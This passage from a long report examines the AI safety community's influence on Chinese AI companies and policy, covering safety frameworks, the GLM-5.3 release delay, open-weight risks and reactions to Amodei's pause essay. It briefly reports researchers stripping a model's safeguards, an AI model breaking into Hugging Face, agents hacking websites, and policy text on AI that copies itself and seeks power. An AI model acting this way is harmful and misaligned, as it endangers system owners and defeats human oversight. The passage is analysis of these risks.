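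The community's own funders can probably spend most safely outside China. They can pay for a meeting in London, or for a Chinese student to spend a year at a Western research group, without setting up an organisation in Beijing. A student who returns to China will still need a job, and for now that job is likely to be with a university, the state or a commercial company.

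## Have Chinese AI companies adopted the community's safety practices?

Chinese AI companies have made many of the same promises as Western ones, but by July 2026 Zhipu AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek had still not published the safety policies those promises call for. The clearest sign of changed behaviour came a month later, when Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, held back a model's weights (its trained parameters) for two weeks while it worked on safeguards, because the model was unexpectedly good at hacking.

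### What a full framework contains

The frontier safety framework came out of the safety community. METR, the evaluation group whose work Anthropic drew on in 2023, began inside the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded. The basic idea was that a company would promise to stop if tests produced results it had specified in advance. It could do this without agreeing that AI was about to become dangerous.

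A full framework explains how the company looks for ways its models could cause a catastrophe, which measurable thresholds it will test them against, what safeguards it will add as a model approaches those thresholds, and who can block a release. The most serious thresholds are often called red lines. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), a developer whose model crosses a red line must pause until it has worked out how to make the system safe. A developer can also set a separate red line for releasing a model's weights, which matters a great deal in China.

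Western practice has changed since 2023. METR's (2025) example framework for developers to copy drew mainly on the European Union's code of practice and only secondarily on the companies' own policies. As legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). But all of them except xAI also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. A Chinese company that followed the Western example now would therefore be copying frameworks with weaker promises, written in large part because of foreign law.

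### Promises in Seoul and Beijing

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. Later in 2025, AI Frontiers found that no Chinese signatory had kept the promise, though it also called compliance elsewhere "patchy".

China's AI Industry Alliance, which is part of the government think tank CAICT, produced a domestic version of the Seoul commitments in December 2024. Seventeen companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The text closely mirrored the Seoul commitments, so its drafters almost certainly worked from them. The community did influence the alliance, but indirectly, since the idea passed from METR and Anthropic to Western governments and then to an international summit before reaching it. Concordia's Brian Tse sits on the alliance's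 safety committee and may have influenced the text, but his membership alone does not show that he did.

The companies renewed their pledge at the World AI Conference in July 2025, this time under CnAISDA. The new version put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. It asked companies to do more to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls a "possible nod" to preventing catastrophic misuse. The request names no weapon, test or threshold, so no one can check whether a company has complied. DeepSeek did not join the second round.

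### Yellow lines and red lines

The most detailed Chinese framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia, which published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that same month. They meant it as an example for developers to adopt. It works roughly as follows for biological weapons:

1. The developer names an outcome it will not accept. One of the framework's red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents".
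2. It sets a yellow line short of that outcome, as an early warning that a model is becoming dangerous.
3. It tests the model's knowledge and skills. The framework suggests two biology benchmarks, one of which, WMDP-Bio, comes from a project that the Center for AI Safety helped to lead.
4. It places the model in a zone. A green model can go ahead with ordinary precautions. A yellow one needs stronger protection and more oversight first. A red one may face limits on release or even on further development.
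5. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

The laboratory's paper *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) describes the yellow line as "intended to complement and extend" frameworks such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policies. That acknowledgement and Concordia's role as co-author are better evidence of influence than anything in the industry pledges. The laboratory also adapted the idea by combining it with Zhou Bowen's principle that safety should improve as fast as capability.

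Its researchers then used the framework to test Chinese and foreign models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that no model had crossed a red line. None had crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The laboratory ran tests with Inspect, a program from Britain's AI safety institute. AI Frontiers reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark saw the laboratory's work moving closer to British and American evaluations.

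*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the tests that February, and a second version of the framework followed in July. But the reassuring result on hacking did not hold for long. Thirteen months after the laboratory published it, Zhipu decided that one of its own models was too capable at hacking to release immediately.

### What companies publish

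DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 and published a peer-reviewed paper about it in *Nature* that September. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper as an example of good practice. It also cites the paper's warnings that a model that reasons better gives more workable help to someone who gets past its safeguards, and that further training can weaken those safeguards. Peer review could not affect the release, because anyone had been able to download R1 for eight months when the paper appeared.

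The press reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had also privately tested its models for frontier risks. If so, it was doing some of what a framework requires without publishing one. But unless a company publishes the results, outsiders cannot tell how hard the tests were or whether a bad result would have stopped a release.

Alibaba and Zhipu disclose somewhat more. The Future of Life Institute says Alibaba is more open than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. It also says Zhipu is more transparent than other Chinese companies and has built some safety research into its products. Zhipu has also used NetEase's tests for dangerous capabilities.

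The institute's index is the most systematic comparison of Chinese and Western companies. Its latest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected evidence until 3 June from company documents, research papers, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall grade.

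| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies are far behind Anthropic, but so are several Western ones. The French company Mistral came last, and Elon Musk's xAI also failed. Zhipu and DeepSeek received lower overall grades than in the previous edition.

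Grades like these depend heavily on what a company chooses to make public. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to separate poor transparency from poor practice and that it cannot verify companies' claims. Zhipu answered its survey but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports. Consistent with this, the Chinese companies did best on current harms, where the grade depends heavily on benchmark results and less on what a company discloses. Zhipu and Alibaba beat Meta in that category. All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, which covers the tests developers run themselves and the outside testing they allow.

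Another objection is that the index favours companies that write and publish their own rules, which is more common in the United States and Europe than in China. To reduce this bias, the institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation and included Zeng Yi on the panel. Even so, the report criticises all three Chinese companies for leaving extreme risks to the government, which it calls "complete passivity". Chinese rules cover loss of control in less detail than forbidden speech, so the companies could not easily defend themselves by arguing that binding rules are worth more than voluntary promises, even now that Western companies have weakened theirs.

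The institute also has ties to the community, and its indicators reflect what the community thinks companies should do. The index is therefore useful for measuring how far a company has adopted the community's practices, though it is a questionable measure of how safe the company's products are. Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published a framework, which is a matter of fact regardless of the institute's views.

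### What worries a company first

Chinese AI companies have good reason to assign most of their safety engineers to political content, even if their managers think catastrophic risk is the more serious problem. The internet regulator can find politically unacceptable answers by asking a chatbot questions, and a chatbot that gives them can fail the regulator's checks, which delays its launch. Help with a biological weapon is much harder to test for and may never lead to an attack. Even if it did, investigators might not be able to trace the help to a particular model. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Chinese idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the one many Western researchers have in mind.

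The regulator's demands affect companies differently. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes nine days of visits in May 2026 to DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba Cloud and others. The author heard that the regulator was leaving companies fairly free for now, although they depend on it for permits. In the author's tests, models from Zhipu and Moonshot were more willing to discuss human rights in China than those from Alibaba and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's had become stricter after China's leaders praised the company and government services adopted its models.

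The safety problem staff talked about most was keeping AI agents within limits. A developer who trained agents said the main difficulty was stopping them from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own internal safety framework and drawn on METR's work. This is unusually direct evidence that the community's research has reached engineers inside a Chinese company. The author concluded that the companies were not concerned with artificial general intelligence, so the team seems to have used the research because it helped with a problem they already had.

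These were short meetings with a few people at each company, and the author warns that the hosts wanted to make a good impression. The author still found that competition was pushing companies to release agents quickly and deal with problems later, although companies trying to impress Western visitors might be expected to exaggerate their interest in catastrophic risk. The industry seemed to assume that everyone should do as much as possible before the authorities gave them "a tap on the shoulder".

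### How far Zhipu has gone

Zhipu has had more documented contact with the community's ideas than any other large Chinese developer. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, attended the scientists' dialogue in Beijing in March 2024 and signed the statement calling for red lines. Attending and signing meet the first two levels of influence, exposure and public agreement. Two months later, the company signed the Seoul commitments.

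There is less evidence of lasting institutions inside Zhipu. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited the company with some useful measures for responding to incidents and limiting the dangers of models it uses internally. But the institute found no clear governance structure for safety and no channel for employees to report concerns. Zhipu may have both without outsiders knowing, but a framework is supposed to make clear who can stop a release.

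Zhipu has made slow progress on written commitments. It missed the February 2025 deadline it had accepted in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that by December 2025 Zhipu had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk, but the next edition reported that it still had no published framework. In November 2026 Zhipu and Concordia published their guide, by Tse and colleagues, to managing the risks of open-weight models. Three of its eight authors are from Zhipu. The guide is much more specific than the Seoul promise, but its recommendations are not binding on Zhipu.

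The company had already changed its conduct by then. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. Zhipu writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Only the speed can have surprised Zhipu, because Axios reports that it had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws.

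Zhipu also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Concordia's Gabriel Wagner said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing weights. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights have been public since 28 August.

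This meets the test for the fifth level, though only for two weeks. The company found a dangerous capability and changed its release plans because of it. It is harder to say how much credit the community deserves. Concordia and Zhipu published their guide within three months of the delay, so they were probably in contact at the time, but that does not show that Concordia suggested the delay. Zhipu may have followed American companies, which had recently restricted their own strongest hacking models. It also had reason to be careful about the government. Shen (2026) reported in July, in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, that policy analysts thought Beijing might soon change its approach to open models. A company that showed it could control a release might hope to avoid stricter rules.

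The safeguards were weak even after the delay. Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 and found that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos Preview on some hacking tasks, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Anthropic's researchers got past the model's safeguards with fairly simple techniques. They also made an altered version that refused fewer dangerous requests and could still do most of its normal work. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and sells access to closed models, so it has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous. But its result agrees with what Zhipu and Concordia say about how easily users can remove such protections.

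### Why open weights are a problem for the framework

Most Western safety frameworks assume that the developer keeps the model on its own servers. If the model turns out to be moderately dangerous, the developer can check who its customers are, block certain requests, watch for abuse, close accounts or even withdraw the model. It can do none of this for copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

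Tse and colleagues apply this to the zones in the Shanghai framework. Developers can still release green models openly but should not do so with red ones, so the main difficulty is with yellow models. A closed developer would release a yellow model with restrictions, but an open developer cannot enforce them. The guide recommends releasing such a model in stages, giving access only to vetted researchers, or offering it through the developer's servers while deciding whether to publish the weights. It uses GLM-5.3 as an example.

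Open developers also have to test differently. A closed developer can test its model with the safeguards in place, because customers will use it that way, but an open developer has to assume that someone will remove them. The guide therefore recommends setting lower thresholds than for a closed model with the same abilities, and testing the most dangerous version that a skilled and well-funded team could make from the weights. Most users could not make that version themselves, but one team could publish it for everyone.

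Some safeguards should survive release better than others. The guide describes filtering dangerous material out of the training data as especially promising, because a model cannot easily recover knowledge it never had. But a user can supply the missing information later, and researchers do not yet know exactly which data produce which abilities. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it cannot help a company that discovers a problem just before launch, as Zhipu did.

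The guide leaves out loss of control, the danger the community worries about most. It says there is no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes this risk worse than keeping a model closed, and promises to add the risk if such evidence appears. This reasoning is questionable, because a developer can shut down a closed model that behaves dangerously but cannot recall copies of an open one. The broader framework from Shanghai has red lines for loss of control, but the version for open models, which are the main products of several leading Chinese developers, covers only misuse and accidents.

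### The case for openness

Chinese developers have several reasons to accept these difficulties. Open models helped them catch up. After ChatGPT appeared, many Chinese laboratories began by building on Meta's Llama, whose weights were public, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). They now attract users around the world by giving away their own models. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. The Chinese government has also supported open models. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Xi Jinping spoke of a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", quoted in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

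Developers also argue that openness makes AI safer. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said that month that security comes from openness, not barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). Outsiders can examine an open model for flaws, and defenders can adapt it without an American company's permission. Tang's company profits from this position, but an incident that summer supported it. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, safety rules stopped commercial American models from analysing some of the malicious code. Hugging Face instead used an open Zhipu model, which SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) identifies as GLM-5.2.

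Another argument is that an open model does little harm if it only offers what people can already get elsewhere. Tse and colleagues accept this and recommend lighter checks for models well behind the frontier. But the argument gets weaker as Chinese models improve. Cornelißen reports that, on Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding security flaws, but lower than both at exploiting them. The guide recommends standardised tests for open models that match the best closed ones, and reserves outside audits and the most intensive pre-release testing for models that surpass them.

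## How much of the community's thinking is in Chinese government policy?

Several Chinese policy documents call for AI to remain under human control, and one government standards committee has warned that AI systems might try to take control from people. But China's binding rules deal mostly with harmful content, and senior officials write far more about political stability and foreign threats than about loss of control. Chinese leaders were also asking for "controllable" AI before the safety community had much contact with them, so similar wording is weak evidence of the community's influence.

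### From ethical norms to law

The advisory committee that Xue Lan chaired published its ethical norms in September 2021. Under one clause, people have the right to stop an AI system at any time, and developers should "ensure that AI is always under human control". This resembles what a safety researcher in Berkeley might write, but the norms are voluntary and include no test of compliance.

The priorities in China's first binding rules for chatbots, the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, differ from the community's. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites people to overthrow the state. The measures also cover discrimination, privacy and false information, but not loss of control or help with biological weapons.

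The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (October 2023), addressed to a foreign audience, mentions "unpredictable risks" and repeats the demand for human control. The Chinese text, which the cybersecurity site Secrss carries, also asks countries to stop terrorists, extremists and organised criminals from misusing AI. This is close to the community's worry about catastrophic misuse, though the text doesn't name any weapon. It also objects to countries using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in one another's politics.

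At its Third Plenum in July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee promised to establish an "AI safety supervision system". The promise appears in a passage on public safety, alongside disaster response, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. AI Frontiers reports that many observers expected an institute that would test frontier models, but the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) does not supervise anyone.

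The closest match to the community's ideas is in a February 2024 standard for chatbot providers from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. The standard advises caution with AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and mentions biological and chemical weapons. But none of these dangers are among the 31 categories of risk that providers have to test for.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, published in September 2024, applies mainly to private companies. It describes a future in which AI acquires resources on its own, copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. It also warns that AI could help people without expert training make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both versions are guidance, so developers can ignore them without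 breaking the law.

The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is binding but much vaguer. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, data and computing power, strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment", and promoting AI's use (Zou 2026, *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*). Regulators could eventually base tests for dangerous capabilities on the wording on risk, but the article doesn't require any. The revision also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for network operators whose failure to protect a network has especially serious consequences.

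Zou, a law professor in Beijing, mostly discusses faked faces and voices. He also describes September 2026 guidance in which the Supreme People's Court told judges to consider how autonomous an AI system was when deciding who is liable for harm. The guidance could affect companies whose AI agents cause harm, but judges have not yet worked out how to measure autonomy.

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI to be a "trusted tool for humanity" and "always under human control" (Khaliq 2026, *China’s Xi calls for ‘secure, controllable’ AI as competition with US grows*). The first of his four points was openness and innovation, and the second was risk (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) quotes him as saying that the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures against loss of control (防范失控)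 must improve.

Xinhua's reporters then illustrated the danger with biased algorithms, information bubbles and misuse of personal data. Someone who read only their commentary might not realise that "loss of control" could mean a machine resisting shutdown. Still, the speech has given officials a phrase to repeat. In December, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) in People's Daily quoted Xi's call for safe and controllable AI, and called these qualities an increasingly important condition for the technology's development.

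### What *anquan* covers

In the official English text of his speech, Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, but *anquan*, the Chinese word translated as "secure", can equally mean "safe". Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), an English report on a Politburo study session, uses "safe".

Under the Chinese Communist Party's "holistic" approach to national security, protecting people from accidents and protecting the party's rule are part of the same task. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the Ministry of State Security warned that contaminated training data was a fundamental challenge to AI safety. A Western engineer would agree that bad data can make a model unreliable, but the ministry also counted "fabricated narratives" and biased viewpoints as contamination, which makes a politically unwelcome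 answer a safety failure too.

"Controllable" (可控) is also ambiguous. China's 2015 National Security Law calls for core information technology to be secure and controllable, partly so that foreign suppliers cannot spy through it or cut it off. An AI system that a Chinese company runs on Chinese chips could be controllable in this sense even if nobody knew how to correct its goals.

Some of China's technical agencies do use *anquan* more narrowly. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026) treats the safety of AI as distinct from ordinary network and data security, because AI's risks take more forms, are harder to test for, and don't fit existing management methods well. Even so, familiar terms can have different meanings. China Daily (2025) reported that cyberspace and justice officials wanted "red lines and high lines" for AI, but they meant limits set by law, not the bans on dangerous AI behaviour that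 the IDAIS scientists had called for.

### The state security minister's list

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. On 13 September 2026 he published an article on AI in a magazine run by the internet regulator. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) called it one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the technology's dangers.

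In Cowhig's (2026) translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen first summarises Xi's guidance under eight headings, the first of which treats AI as a strategic industry. Innovation is to be the main driving force and security the minimum requirement. Chen then lists six risks. A convenient way to compare these with the community's priorities is to look at the five dangers that Concordia's monitoring platform tests for.

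| Chen's order | What he warns about | Closest danger on Concordia's platform |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Political security | Hostile forces using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict | Manipulation |
| 2. Cyberattacks | AI that finds software flaws and writes malware cheaply | Cyberattacks |
| 3. Espionage and leaks | Foreign agencies gathering data, and Chinese users giving sensitive data to foreign AI products | None |
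| 4. Technological monopoly | Countries ahead in AI using export controls, standards and closed models to hold others back | None |
| 5. Social governance | Laws falling behind, opaque algorithms, and unclear responsibility for automated decisions | None, though it touches on human oversight |
| 6. Warfare | Algorithms that help select targets and decide battles | None |

Chen's headings include none of Concordia's other three dangers, which are biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. etnet's *國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026) summarises his passage on automated decisions, which raises a problem related to loss of control. But the passage is about who is responsible for a decision, while the community asks whether anyone could stop the system that made it.

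The overlap on manipulation is also smaller than it looks in the table. Concordia tests whether a model can manipulate people in general. Chen worries about foreigners and other "hostile forces" using AI against the party, and says this directly threatens China's "political, institutional and ideological security" (as translated in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026).

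Chen and the community agree most about hacking. According to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, he named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which AI systems attack and defend against one another. The IDAIS statement from London and Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 had earlier reflected the same worry. Chen's interest can be explained without the community's influence, since his ministry's work already includes protecting critical infrastructure from foreign hackers.

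Under his fourth risk, Chen objects to closed-source ecosystems because they help leading countries exclude others, but many safety researchers in the community worry more about releasing the weights of dangerous models.

UDN's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」* lists Chen's seven remedies in his order: party leadership over the internet and data; coordination between departments; risk monitoring; technological innovation; law; public education and mobilisation; and international cooperation. For monitoring, he wants an AI supervision platform that gives early warnings, and regular guidance for companies and government departments. He also wants faster progress on laws covering AI research, development and use. Such laws could one day require developers to test for loss of control, but China Daily's detailed account mentions no such tests and no threshold at which a developer would have to stop.

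Chen's priorities have changed little. Liu reported in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* that Chen's 2023 article in the same magazine described online rumours as the most prevalent hazard. Jiang (2025) reported in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* that in 2025 Chen called foreign suppression of Chinese technology the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity. By 2026 AI had become much better at hacking, and he added that to an existing list of threats.

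As intelligence minister, Chen is bound to emphasise enemies. According to the China Leadership Monitor, China set up his ministry in 1983 partly because it feared foreign infiltration as the country opened up. His article is therefore a better guide to what the security services want than to the views of the whole government. It fits the analyst Kendra Schaefer's argument, on the Trivium China Podcast, that Beijing does take AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem.

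### Who can give orders

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has the most direct power over AI companies. It decides which chatbots can launch, and it led the seven agencies that issued the 2023 rules. It also has to help the industry grow. Its chief engineer, Wu Dong, said that China would keep prioritising AI development in its 2026–30 plan (Li, 2025, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*).

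The Ministry of State Security can treat AI as a matter of espionage or political stability. The industry ministry oversees much of the technology sector and CAICT, which tests models. The National Development and Reform Commission influences economic plans and investment, so it has more reason to ask how quickly factories and hospitals are adopting AI than whether a model might deceive its developers.

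People who worry specifically about frontier risk mostly work outside these agencies. Xue and Andrew Yao are professors, and Zhou Bowen runs a laboratory and TC260's AI safety group. Singer and colleagues note that policy ideas often reach China's leaders mainly through academics, many of whom advise senior party figures. So these scientists may have more influence than their formal positions suggest. But if Yao became convinced that a new model could help someone make a pathogen, he would have to persuade an agency to stop the model's release, and that agency would probably have to consult others with different priorities.

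TC260 is the group's clearest route into policy because it turns broad political instructions into technical guidance. That may be why power-seeking AI appears in its framework and not in the Cybersecurity Law. A committee of specialists can easily add a paragraph about a speculative danger, but a law requiring companies to test for it would need agreement from agencies that also want those companies to grow.

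### Where "under human control" came from

The phrase that AI should be "always under human control" is a good test of the community's influence, because it has remained in use from the 2021 norms to Xi's speech in 2026.

The timing counts against a large role for the community. The phrase appeared in China two years before the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and the first IDAIS meeting. Xi made his broader demand even earlier. People's Daily's *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026) quotes his October 2018 instruction to the Politburo to study and prevent AI's potential risks and protect national security. He also asked then for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. But Western writing about loss of control was available in China by 2018, so the timing does not rule out influence.

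Xinhua's commentary on the 2026 speech traces Xi's position to China's own 2023 initiative. The absence of a Western source proves little about Western influence, because party writers usually cite party leaders and earlier official documents, whatever else they have read.

The strongest evidence of the community's influence is its contact with people involved in Chinese AI policy. Xue, whose committee wrote the 2021 norms, later signed two IDAIS statements and co-wrote the May 2024 *Science* article on extreme risks. A week after the article came out, his school at Tsinghua University published a full Chinese translation in *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024). The Third Plenum made its promise on AI two months after the article, and TC260 published its framework two months after that.

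Other Chinese advocates made the warnings easier for officials to accept. *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), from a Chinese AI ethics institute, defended both the extinction statement and the open letter calling for a pause. It argued that controlling AI's risks ensures "steady and healthy development", the party's usual justification for regulation.

Singer and colleagues think the scientists behind CnAISDA may have influenced China's leaders, and cite a speech by Xi as a sign of it. Their caution is justified, because advisers can supply a phrase, an argument or a draft, but outsiders rarely see which version a leader read. Some of the contact also ran through institutions outside the community. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), whose founding chair was Fu Ying, has worked with the Brookings Institution since October 2019,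 according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Brookings is a mainstream Washington think tank, so ideas that came through it aren't necessarily the community's.

The competing explanation is that the party wants control over everything that could threaten it, now including AI. Chinese officials also practise "bottom-line thinking", which means preparing for the worst case and deciding in advance what must not happen. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, uses that idea to propose safety thresholds and worst-case planning to prevent an AI "Chernobyl". Weng was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, so his paper is weak evidence of what leaders believe, but it shows that someone can reach proposals much like the community's from the party's own principles.

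The second explanation is stronger for Xi's phrase. The party was already asking for secure and controllable technology in 2015, so it would probably have wanted AI under human control even if LessWrong had never existed. Xue and his colleagues may have supplied the wording, but they did not have to persuade the party to care about control.

TC260's warnings are harder to explain in this way, because a general wish for control does not lead naturally to concern about a system that copies itself, acquires resources and seeks power. Those ideas were central to the community's writing for years, and by 2024 mainstream scientists were discussing them too. The committee's first warning appeared shortly before the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, so the meeting cannot have been its source, though it may have encouraged the more detailed text in September. Concordia helps write national standards, but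 no public record shows that its staff proposed either passage, and there is no sign that the community funded them. The most likely route for the ideas to reach the committee was through Chinese scientists who followed the international debate, so the community deserves some credit for the ideas but much less for their adoption.

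## Why do many in China distrust warnings from American AI safety advocates?

Some of the most outspoken Americans on AI risk ask Chinese scientists to treat AI as a danger to everyone, but also want Washington to hold China back by denying its companies the chips they need to build it. Many people in China conclude that the warnings are a pretext for the restrictions. People in the AI safety community disagree about whether to combine the warnings with support for the restrictions.

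### A slowdown with conditions

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, caused more anger than any other argument. Amodei says he is not part of effective altruism, so the community is not responsible for everything he writes.

Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

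Under his plan, each company would first give outside evaluators, such as METR, much the same access as its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

The plan treats China as a threat now and a partner later. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, because otherwise China would overtake them and might dominate them militarily. He therefore wanted that lead to be "as large as possible". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he asked Washington to withhold advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling, and stop unauthorised distillation (training one model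 on another's outputs).

Amodei reasons that the restrictions provide the time that makes a slowdown safe. From Beijing's perspective, they require China to fall further behind before negotiating. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its computing power.

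Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk broadly supported Amodei's essay but did not address its proposals on China, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

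### Officials and state media

Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said two days after the first essay that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. State newspapers were harsher, with Global Times calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" and China Daily a "self-serving bid for profit". Guo's remarks give the government's position, and the newspapers show which attacks the party was happy to see in print, but neither shows how worried officials were about AI itself. The state security minister's own list of AI dangers came out the same weekend.

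Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* contains two serious objections. Xiang Ligang, a veteran technology commentator, said Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead over it. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said companies gain from making AI sound dangerous. A company that governments see as "strategic infrastructure" becomes more valuable, and new competitors find it harder to enter the market.

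Many Americans share this suspicion. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, but a company can profit from a warning that is true. The slowdown is harder to explain as a sales tactic, since Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

### The scholars who wanted to cooperate

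Xiao Qian's reaction matters more to the community. She is vice dean of the Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan heads, and her department had taken part in informal talks with Americans about AI risk. She told the Financial Times (Olcott, Leahy and colleagues) that Chinese safety experts wanted to work with the United States on the most serious risks, but that the essay had left them worried and disappointed because it suggested less room for cooperation than they had expected. She said that tying safety to national security made joint work harder.

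Xiao also spoke to Global Times, where she emphasised a commercial motive, saying Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from China's fast-improving open models. She may well believe both things, but readers who saw only one of the interviews would have got very different ideas of her views, depending on the newspaper.

Two other scholars blamed American policy. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said in a syndicated news report carried by NDTV that China wanted Washington to lift export controls and take Chinese companies off its blacklists. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, told Olcott and colleagues that attributing Chinese progress to distillation created political pressure against working together.

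These scholars belong to a small group who already talk to foreigners about AI risk. They work at Chinese universities and were speaking publicly about a sensitive subject, so they had reason to stay close to the government's position. But they wanted the dialogue to succeed, so they had little to gain from pretending to be disappointed.

### A DeepSeek engineer's reply

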